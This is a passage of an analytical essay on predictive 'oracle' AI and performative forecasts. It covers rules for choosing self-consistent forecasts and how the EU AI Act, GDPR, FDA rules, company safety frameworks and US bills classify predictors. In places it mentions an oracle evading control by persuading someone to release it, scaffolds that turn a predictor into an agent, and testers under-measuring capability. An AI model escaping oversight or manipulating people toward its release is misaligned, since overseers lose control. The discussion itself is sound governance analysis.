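In LawZero's design, the scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no forecast would remain accurate once published, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the example of the regulator who guarantees deposits whenever the forecast exceeds 10 percent, the scaffold would announce a 10 percent chance of a run when the actual chance is 15 percent.

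A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the newspaper should announce 60 percent, which would give a sound bank a 60 percent chance of a run. The later proposal seems better here, though it makes the choice depend on the consequences.

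These are the results of each rule for the newspaper, using the same reaction function throughout:

| How the forecast is picked | Announced | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Best quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Best exponential score, *K* = 100 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Best mirror-image exponential score | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| Stable training that starts at 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Stable training that starts at 70% | 90% | 90% |
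| Self-consistent forecast closest to even odds | 60% | 60% |
| Self-consistent forecast with the least predicted harm | 10% | 10% |

The scaffold also requires the reaction function, most of which can't be observed. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10 percent, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had published 90 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem, and Heitzig lists it among the open questions for his proposal.

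### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig would take the choice away from the oracle by having it report a set of probabilities. A reader may take seriously the whole set or any part of it, so Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from those readings. If several sets qualify, his basic rule is to report the smallest.

In Heitzig's start-up example, the self-consistent forecasts are 10, 80 and 90 percent, although 80 is unstable. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40 percent. He also assumes that a wide range of probabilities unsettles the founder and pulls the result back towards 40 percent.

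The calculation starts with no answer and repeatedly adds whatever could happen next:

1. No answer leads to a 40 percent chance of success, so 40 goes into the set.
2. Announcing 40 percent would lower the chance to 31, so 31 goes in.
3. Announcing 31 percent would lower it to 23, and announcing both 31 and 40 would lead to 27, so 23 and 27 go in.
4. The process continues until it adds nothing new.

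The numbers move down towards 10 and never pass the unstable point at 80. The smallest set therefore contains everything from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered values up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90, although either would come true if announced. If the founder weren't unsettled by ambiguity and the oracle could report only unbroken ranges, the answer would simply be the range from 10 to 40 percent.

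Heitzig's alternative starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent forecasts, then finds the smallest set that contains them. The answer is then everything from 10 to 90 percent. This treats the hopeful and gloomy forecasts alike, but the founder learns very little from it. If she takes the range at face value, her chance of success ends up at about 41 percent, almost the same as if she had never asked.

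Both answers follow from a fixed rule, so the oracle makes no choice. But the designer must choose between the rules, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", and the founder would get very different advice under each. The smallest set also depends heavily on the baseline, which is her chance without an answer. If that had been 85 percent, the same procedure would have moved up towards 90. With the wide range, readers make part of the choice, since investors who decide to believe 90 percent can make it true.

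These proposals mostly move the choice from the model to the designer. That is still worth doing, because people can read, debate and change a written rule, whereas they might not notice a preference in a model's parameters. But it brings back the question of whose values to use, which oracles were supposed to avoid. A rule such as "prefer the less harmful forecast" is easy to accept when the other forecast would cause a bank run, but in an election where a published forecast of either candidate's victory would come true, the rule would in effect let the designer pick the winner.

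### Users who want to do harm

These methods of grading or choosing answers do little to stop a user who wants to cause harm. Hudson's theorem helps decision-makers find the action they most prefer, whatever it is, so it would help an attacker compare plans as much as it would help a regulator. A counterfactual oracle could be even more useful to an attacker, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast and so nobody warned the victims.

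Heitzig's sets make no difference to many dangerous questions. Whether a procedure yields a toxin doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, so the set contains only one probability. When an announcement can affect the outcome, a set may reveal too much. A speculator who has bet against a bank, and learns that forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would each be accurate if announced, knows which one to spread to make the bank more likely to fail.

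Restricting the model to a short list of allowed answers gives somewhat more protection, since a "yes" or "no" can't contain a recipe. But a user who already has candidate recipes could still ask which ones work.

Protection against these users has to come from restricting who may ask and filtering the answers, as Fornasiere and colleagues propose. Heitzig's sets could improve the filter, even if they don't improve the answers. If the limit on the chance of harm is 5 percent, a guardrail that estimates 4 percent would release the answer. If it instead estimated a range of 1 to 12 percent, it could withhold the answer or pass the question to a person, who would have to judge what the asker intended.

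## How product and data-protection law classifies predictions

Some of these restrictions come from law. Lenders, hospitals and police forces were using predictive models long before anyone proposed Scientist AI, and legislators have had to decide whether a system that only informs a person needs regulating. In the European Union, the answer depends much more on what the prediction is for and whom it is about than on whether the system has an actuator.

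### Predictions count as influence

The OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs need only be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". The EU adopted almost the same wording in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A predictor is therefore an AI system under the Act even if it has no actuators. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that AI systems "are not passive" and actively affect their surroundings.

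The bank-run model easily meets the rest of the definition. An AI system must have some autonomy, but computing a number that no person specified is enough. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the weekend retraining makes no difference. It must also have an objective, which can be as simple as minimising a cost function. LawZero's researchers would say that a model trained with a standard log loss has no goal, but both descriptions can be right, because an objective in the legal sense doesn't imply a preference about what happens in the world.

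The Commission excludes some very simple predictors, such as a program that always predicts the historical average of a share price or one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. A bank-run model that only reported how often banks had failed in the past would probably be excluded too. The exclusion depends on the method used, regardless of the prediction's effect. Depositors might panic over a published average just as they would over a neural network's output, and in Merton's parable a rumour was enough to start a bank run.

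The guidelines may also exclude some credit scores from the Act. They list logistic regression, which lenders have long used to estimate the probability of default, among the well-established methods that don't go beyond "basic data processing". But the passage is about systems that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, so it isn't clear that it would exclude a credit score based on logistic regression. If it did, a lender could avoid the Act by choosing an older method, though a rejected borrower would be no better off. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

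### Forecasts about people

The AI Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. It bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires some others, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

One of the bans, in force since 2 February 2025, forbids anyone in the EU to use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality. A program that predicts from a man's age, debts and address that he will become a burglar is illegal, even if a police officer decides what to do about the prediction. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban also doesn't cover software that predicts only where crime will happen, such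 as the kind Ensign and colleagues simulated for Oakland, although its feedback loop could send every officer to one neighbourhood.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. One listed use is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud.

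Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. Human involvement can't change that purpose, so a lender that asks a loan officer to approve every refusal still has a high-risk system. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. A credit-scoring system is also high-risk even if the agency that runs it never lends money and only passes the scores to others. Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent therefore makes little difference to this classification.

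The draft also covers predictors that are part of a larger system. Suppose one model estimates a loan applicant's future income, a second estimates their future spending, and a third uses both estimates to make a recommendation about the loan. The Commission would assess all three as a single system, because together they influence the decision. This avoids the problem with the chess-move classifier, which looked harmless until someone executed its labels. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

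### The exemption for preparatory work

The nearest thing in the AI Act to an "it only informs" defence is in *Article 6*, which the European Commission publishes in its online guide to the Act. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

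- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission interprets the last condition narrowly, so it does not cover every forecast that a person reads before deciding. Software that finds the laws relevant to a claim for public benefits could qualify, because it does not assess the particular claim, but software that recommends granting the claim could not. A forecast about a particular case is usually more like the recommendation than the legal search. The Commission is similarly strict about procedural tasks. Even labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to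 the person deciding, or scoring them, would probably not count as one.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or likely behaviour. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, so a credit-scoring system can't be exempt, however small a part its score plays in the lender's decision. For other systems, the provider initially decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

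None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the ban on crime predictions.

Even after those dates, the duties will cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This leaves open whether retraining a model counts as a significant change of design. Suppose a company starts selling a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and retrains it every weekend. If retraining doesn't count, the model could remain outside the rules for years, even after all its parameters had changed.

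### A duty to control feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

A credit-scoring model can easily get into a feedback loop. Suppose it overestimates the risk of default in one district, and lenders refuse everyone there. Nobody in the district can then prove the model wrong by repaying a loan, so retraining never corrects the error. One remedy would be to lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects and train it on whether they repay.

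The duty fits this case well because the output is biased, but it is harder to apply to a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate, but the model predicts 20 percent. The lender charges more, the higher payments make the loan harder to repay, and the chance of default rises to 20 percent. The forecast is now accurate, and retraining will reinforce it. A court might still call it biased because it began as an error, but a developer could point to a perfect calibration record.

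Periodic retraining also raises the question of whether a system counts as adaptive. The European Commission describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. A developer that replaces one frozen model with another every weekend might argue that its model never learns in use, but the feedback loop would be the same as if it did. Article 15 also doesn't forbid a developer to keep whichever version was most accurate in use, and that kind of selection taught Krueger and colleagues' small learners to steer.

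Developers of other systems have no such duty, but the 2026 amendments make voluntary action easier. They may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct harmful biases, provided this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. The European Union specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, but adds that the permission creates no obligation.

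### A probability that is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She told the company to disclose the data it held about her and to erase data she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

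The argument that SCHUFA "only predicts" had a good basis in the wording of the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. If the lender alone had made a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA.

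In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The court reasoned that a "decision" can be any of a number of acts that affect a person, including calculating a probability. The credit agency SCHUFA calculated its score automatically, and the effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

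The judges also worried about leaving a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to OQ. The lender might have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling makes such scoring illegal unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Those safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. These rules already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, and they cover scores from logistic regression as well as from neural networks.

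How far the ruling extends is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, pointed out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how much weight lenders give the scores. Suppose one bank refuses 95% of applicants who score below some level, while another refuses only 40% because its staff weigh other evidence. The same score might count as a decision at the first bank but only as information at the second.

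The court looked at how much the outcome depended on the forecast, which nobody could have learned by inspecting SCHUFA's model. In the mathematics of performative prediction, this is close to asking how steep the reaction function is. The court's approach seems right, but it is difficult for a company that sells predictions, because its legal duties depend partly on how its customers use them.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

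In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions, and so doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software.

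Here, having a human read the output can change the software's legal class, but only if the reader can check how the software produced it. A program that outputs a 20 percent chance of survival with no explanation doesn't qualify, because a doctor can't review how it got the number. A program that rates mammograms also doesn't qualify, because it analyses images.

This condition is a sensible safeguard against unexplained errors, though experiments on automation bias found that people who can check a machine's advice often don't. It protects less against the harm that van Amsterdam and colleagues described. The model in their cancer example used only a tumour's growth rate, so a doctor could easily have understood and confirmed its forecasts. If the hospital had presented these forecasts as advice to doctors, the software would probably have met all four conditions. But reviewing the basis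 for a forecast wouldn't have revealed that the wrong patients were losing radiotherapy, because the doctors needed to know how each kind of tumour responds to treatment.

When software does count as a medical device, manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for significant changes, which is a problem if the software updates itself. Since December 2022, American law has allowed them to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them, and what risks the changes might bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance as part of the original one.

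Under these plans, a harmful model can be approved if the tests measure only how well it predicts. Suppose a plan allows a hospital's survival model to be retrained every month, provided that its AUC on recent patients is at least 0.65. At the cancer hospital, where the harm raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, the model would fail this test before it had done any damage and pass it afterwards. A better plan would also require the randomised comparison that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

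### A forecast about a bank

The table applies each rule to the bank-run model and to a model that scores people who want to borrow money.

| Rule | Consumer credit score | Bank-run forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Covered, unless its method is too simple | Covered |
| EU ban on predicting crimes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Annex III high-risk uses | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Not listed |
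| Exemption for preparatory tasks | Unavailable, because the model profiles people | Not needed |
| Duty to control feedback loops | Applies if the model keeps learning | Doesn't apply |
| GDPR rule on automated decisions | Applies if lenders draw strongly on the score | Doesn't apply to a forecast about a company |
| US rules on decision support and planned changes | Not medical software | Not medical software |

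Almost none of these rules apply to the bank-run model, because it makes predictions about a company. The European Commission says that a system intended only to assess companies' creditworthiness, for example from their balance sheets, isn't high-risk. This holds even if the system also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Annex III also covers some critical infrastructure, including road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not banks.

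The high-risk classification doesn't always match how much damage a system could do. A model that helps decide whether one person gets a phone contract can be high-risk, because telecommunications count as an essential service. A model whose forecasts a million depositors read isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate any of them individually. Yet its forecasts could destroy a sound bank, and the depositors may lose far more than the person without a phone.

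A small change of use could alter this, even if the architecture and training method stayed the same. If the bank used the same software to predict which depositors were likely to withdraw their money, it would be profiling them, and data-protection law would apply. If it then used those predictions to decide who could have a loan, the system would probably be high-risk as well.

Because classification depends on intended purpose, unintended influence can also fall outside the rules. Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence elections. A published election forecast could change how people vote, but Annex III would probably not cover it if the developer intended only to inform voters.

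One reason for drawing the line this way is that the high-risk rules aim to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and someone refused a loan because of an opaque score needs a way to challenge it. Another is that a rule for every forecast that might move a market would be much harder to write, since economists and journalists publish such forecasts every day. Other laws also apply, including the EU's rules against market manipulation. But those rules largely target false or misleading information, and a forecast that causes the bank run it predicts may turn out to be accurate.

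The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, and financial stability isn't one of them. Legislators would probably have to amend the Act itself to make the bank-run model high-risk.

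## How frameworks for catastrophic risk classify predictors

Product and data-protection law mostly doesn't cover the bank-run forecast because the forecast isn't about a person. Frameworks for catastrophic risk instead address whether an AI model could contribute to mass deaths, enormous damage or people's loss of control over AI. Companies have written some of these frameworks for themselves, and legislators have written others.

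The bank-run model is too narrow for nearly all of the frameworks. A better test case is a hypothetical general predictor that forecasts more accurately than human experts in every field, including virology, software and finance. A user types a question, and the model, which has no tools, outputs a probability or the most likely continuation of a text. A customer then connects it to a command line with a short program like the regulator's, which prompts the model for what a competent agent would do next and executes the answer. This gives the system an actuator without changing the model's parameters.

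### Thresholds for what a model can do

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

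A model doesn't need tools to cross some of these thresholds. In biology, a model has High capability if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The test predictor could give this help by estimating how likely each version of a procedure is to work.

OpenAI classifies a model as High capability in AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A predictor might meet this threshold without writing any code. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for improving a model, five of which would work, and can test only ten. If they pick at random, they will find 0.5 working ideas on average. If they test the ten ideas the predictor ranks highest, and four of those work, they will have found eight times as many.

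According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology or cyber attacks requires security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model to customers, safeguards against misuse. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls. The framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level. The evidence came from expert assessments and from evaluations of cyber security and agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software. OpenAI might have learned much less about what Astra could do if it had only asked the model questions.

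Persuasion was once a tracked category too. In the first version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category because it thought persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

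Dropping persuasion matters more for a predictor than for an agent, because a predictor has influence mainly through its readers. But the old threshold would probably have missed the newspaper's bank-run forecast too. A depositor who expects a bank to fail has a good reason to withdraw their money, so the forecast doesn't persuade anyone to act against their interest. It also doesn't need to convince nearly everyone, since a bank can fail when only some of its depositors leave.

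Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model crosses this threshold if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. The test predictor could cross it with text alone.

Anthropic's approach has changed the most. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and treated systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, discusses these levels only in an appendix. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for safety work, and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers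 of its models.

Because a Risk Report is an argument, it can account for a model's lack of a command line, which a fixed threshold can't do. But it can also give too much weight to a separation that a customer later removes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own claims about itself. Anthropic has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review.

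### Testing with tools that the product lacks

A company that sells a model without tools may still test it with tools. OpenAI's evaluations are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model with the best scaffolds available, and the Critical thresholds for biology and cyber attacks explicitly cover what a model could do once connected to tools. A predictor sold without tools could therefore reach the Critical level before a customer connects it to any.

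This is a sensible way to classify a model that someone might steal or modify, since adding a command line takes little work. But the result depends on how good the tester's scaffold is. If an attack takes 20 steps and the predictor gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 36 percent of the time. If a better scaffold catches most mistakes and raises the success rate to 99 percent per step, the attack succeeds 82 percent of the time. A company that set its threshold at 50 percent would put the same model in the lower class if it tested with the simpler scaffold.

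Pure predictors are especially easy to underestimate in this way. Today's leading models have had a lot of training inside programs that execute their commands, so a tester can put them into such a program and expect them to cope. The test predictor has had no such training, so a tester would have to discover how to bring out its abilities, for example by asking for the chance that each command would succeed instead of the next command.

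### State laws that start from computing power

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a model if it is general enough to be adapted to many tasks and its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework. Neither threshold depends on whether a model has tools, so if the test predictor's training used enough computing power, it is a frontier model under the law both before and after the customer adds the command line. The law does not cover an equally capable predictor trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer.

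The computing power used for later modifications also counts, so a self-updating model can pass the 10²⁶ threshold through small updates. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's first training and 2 × 10²³ for each weekend's update. The total passes 10²⁶ within a year. The law also requires a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but a long series of small updates might never include a substantial modification.

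Tools matter more to the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A model must contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber attack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
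- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The predictor can help with weapons just by answering questions. A command line would also let it carry out cyberattacks. It might evade control without any tools by talking someone into releasing it, as Armstrong feared an oracle would.

SB 53 covers the company that trains a large predictor, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the harm that performative prediction makes most likely. The definition requires that the model help make a weapon, commit a crime, or escape its developer's control. A forecast that starts a bank run could easily do more than $1 billion in damage without any of these.

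SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Blaming the customer's program for harm done through the command line would be a weak defence for the developer of the test predictor, because the predictor's forecasts determine every command. The defence would be stronger for the investment fund's model, because an employee chose the action and the 20 percent trigger, and the model supplied only a number.

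New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and regulate large developers similarly. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn these three laws into a federal framework, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

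### Rules that count tools and users

The EU's AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

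The European Commission can also place a model in the class by applying the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and computing power, its benchmark results, its level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. Giving the test predictor a command line would therefore strengthen the case for placing it in the class. But a model trained with enough computing power is presumed to belong there even if it has no tools. Its developer may argue that its particular characteristics make it an exception, and the lack of tools is an obvious reason to give. That reason would become much weaker once customers began adding command lines.

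Annex XIII also presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. This user count is more relevant to performative predictions, because a forecast's effect depends on how many people act on it. But it would miss the readers of a newspaper that used a single subscription to publish a forecast to a million depositors.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up in 2025. The code requires developers of models with systemic risk to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they have to look at the model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive people or pursue goals) and its affordances (such as access to tools). They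 also have to consider how much human oversight there is.

The code comes closest of these frameworks to separating the claims inside "it only predicts". A developer who examines a model's propensities partly checks the motivational claim that nothing selects outputs for their effects, and one who examines its affordances checks the practical claim that nobody will connect those outputs to actuators. The code also covers manipulation, so a predictor without tools or goals could still need safeguards because of what its readers might do.

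A predictor could escape these rules if it didn't count as general-purpose. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A version of the test predictor that output only probabilities wouldn't meet this criterion. But the Commission called the criterion indicative and left room for exceptional models that are general without meeting it, so a predictor that could answer questions about everything probably wouldn't be exempt. Its output format could still cause a long argument, even though a short program can turn a list of probabilities into text.

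### Schemes that turn on autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a scheme in 2025 that treats passivity as a reason for lighter rules. He sorts systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. An auction-bidding bot is only autonomous, a small language model is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are riskier and need "major efforts to manage". Aguirre wants nobody to build systems with all three.

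The test predictor is general and highly capable, but it isn't autonomous. Aguirre would allow "smart and general passive 'oracles'", and passive systems would face lighter liability under the scheme. The command line would make the predictor autonomous as well, and the scheme would then prohibit it. This gives developers a stronger incentive to leave tools off than any other framework here.

Aguirre would put a narrow, passive virology model in a higher tier than its lack of generality and autonomy would suggest, because the information it holds is so dangerous. This exception seems right, but it weakens the case for relying on passivity and means that somebody has to judge the content of a predictor's answers as well as properties such as generality and autonomy. A regulator would also have to decide which other subjects deserve an exception. For example, a predictor of bank runs is also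 narrow and passive, and it can do great damage without providing instructions for making anything.

Being passive wouldn't necessarily exempt a very large predictor from restrictions either. Aguirre also wants to limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and thought tools were probably manageable only while they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. A superhuman predictor in late 2026 could be far more powerful than those systems.

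For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre asks for a justified upper bound on the probability of a given failure. LawZero's theorem has the right form to provide one for a predictor, but nobody has measured the two factors in its bound.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides autonomy more finely, into five levels based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement.

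| Level | User's role | What the test predictor's program might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggest a command when the user asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work, with the user free to take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and execute commands, asking for the user's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Work alone, but wait for approval of important commands |
| 5 | Observer | Execute everything while the user watches |

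The same model could work at any of these levels, because developers choose autonomy, in this sense, separately from capability. The essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the level at which an agent works. The certificate for the test predictor would have to cover the program around it, since the model's parameters would be the same at every level.

Before the customer adds the command line, the predictor may not be on the scale, because the essay defines agents as software systems that take actions in an environment and the predictor only outputs answers. At most it would be at level 1, where the user makes the plans and the system offers help.

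The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does many calculations without supervision. A forecasting service that retrains itself every weekend and publishes a number every Monday could be similar, because it has no tools but can run without human involvement. Limiting its agency would keep it from moving money, but its forecasts could still alarm depositors unless a person checked them before publication.

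### A ban based partly on cognitive performance

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI in the United States. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that either equals or surpasses "human cognitive performance" in many different kinds of work, or is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

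The first definition doesn't mention tools, goals or autonomy. A predictor that answers questions better than experts in every field would very probably meet it, even without access to a command line. A weaker model could also meet it, because a system only has to match human performance. The ban covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply even if the predictor never left a sealed laboratory. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and a federal agency created by the bill would supervise the system's destruction.

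The second definition fits a predictor less well, because the test predictor could produce a plan but people or software would have to execute it. The command line would remove much of that difficulty.

Sanders and Casar's best argument against exempting predictors is that their definition also includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities. If owners will keep adding actuators to predictors, a rule should apply before they do. But this rule would also ban a successful Scientist AI along with the agents it is meant to replace or supervise, so developers would gain no legal advantage by making a system honest and free of goals.

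The first definition also wouldn't apply to Aguirre's virology expert or a bank-run forecaster, because narrow systems don't perform well across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a regulator has established rules, and those rules could deal with narrow systems separately.

### Limiting how well a model predicts

Another proposal would have developers limit predictive ability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's measurements as a first step.

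Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss for each word is −ln(*p*), as for the bank-run model, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

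A good predictor can also compress text, because a program can give short codes to the words the model expects. At a perplexity of 4, each word takes two bits on average. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent, and thinks most modern AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training on either.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made this part of a broader plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

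The plan lacks most of what a regulator would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

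Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more welcoming in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that the loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. In his view, it misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. He also thought it was easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

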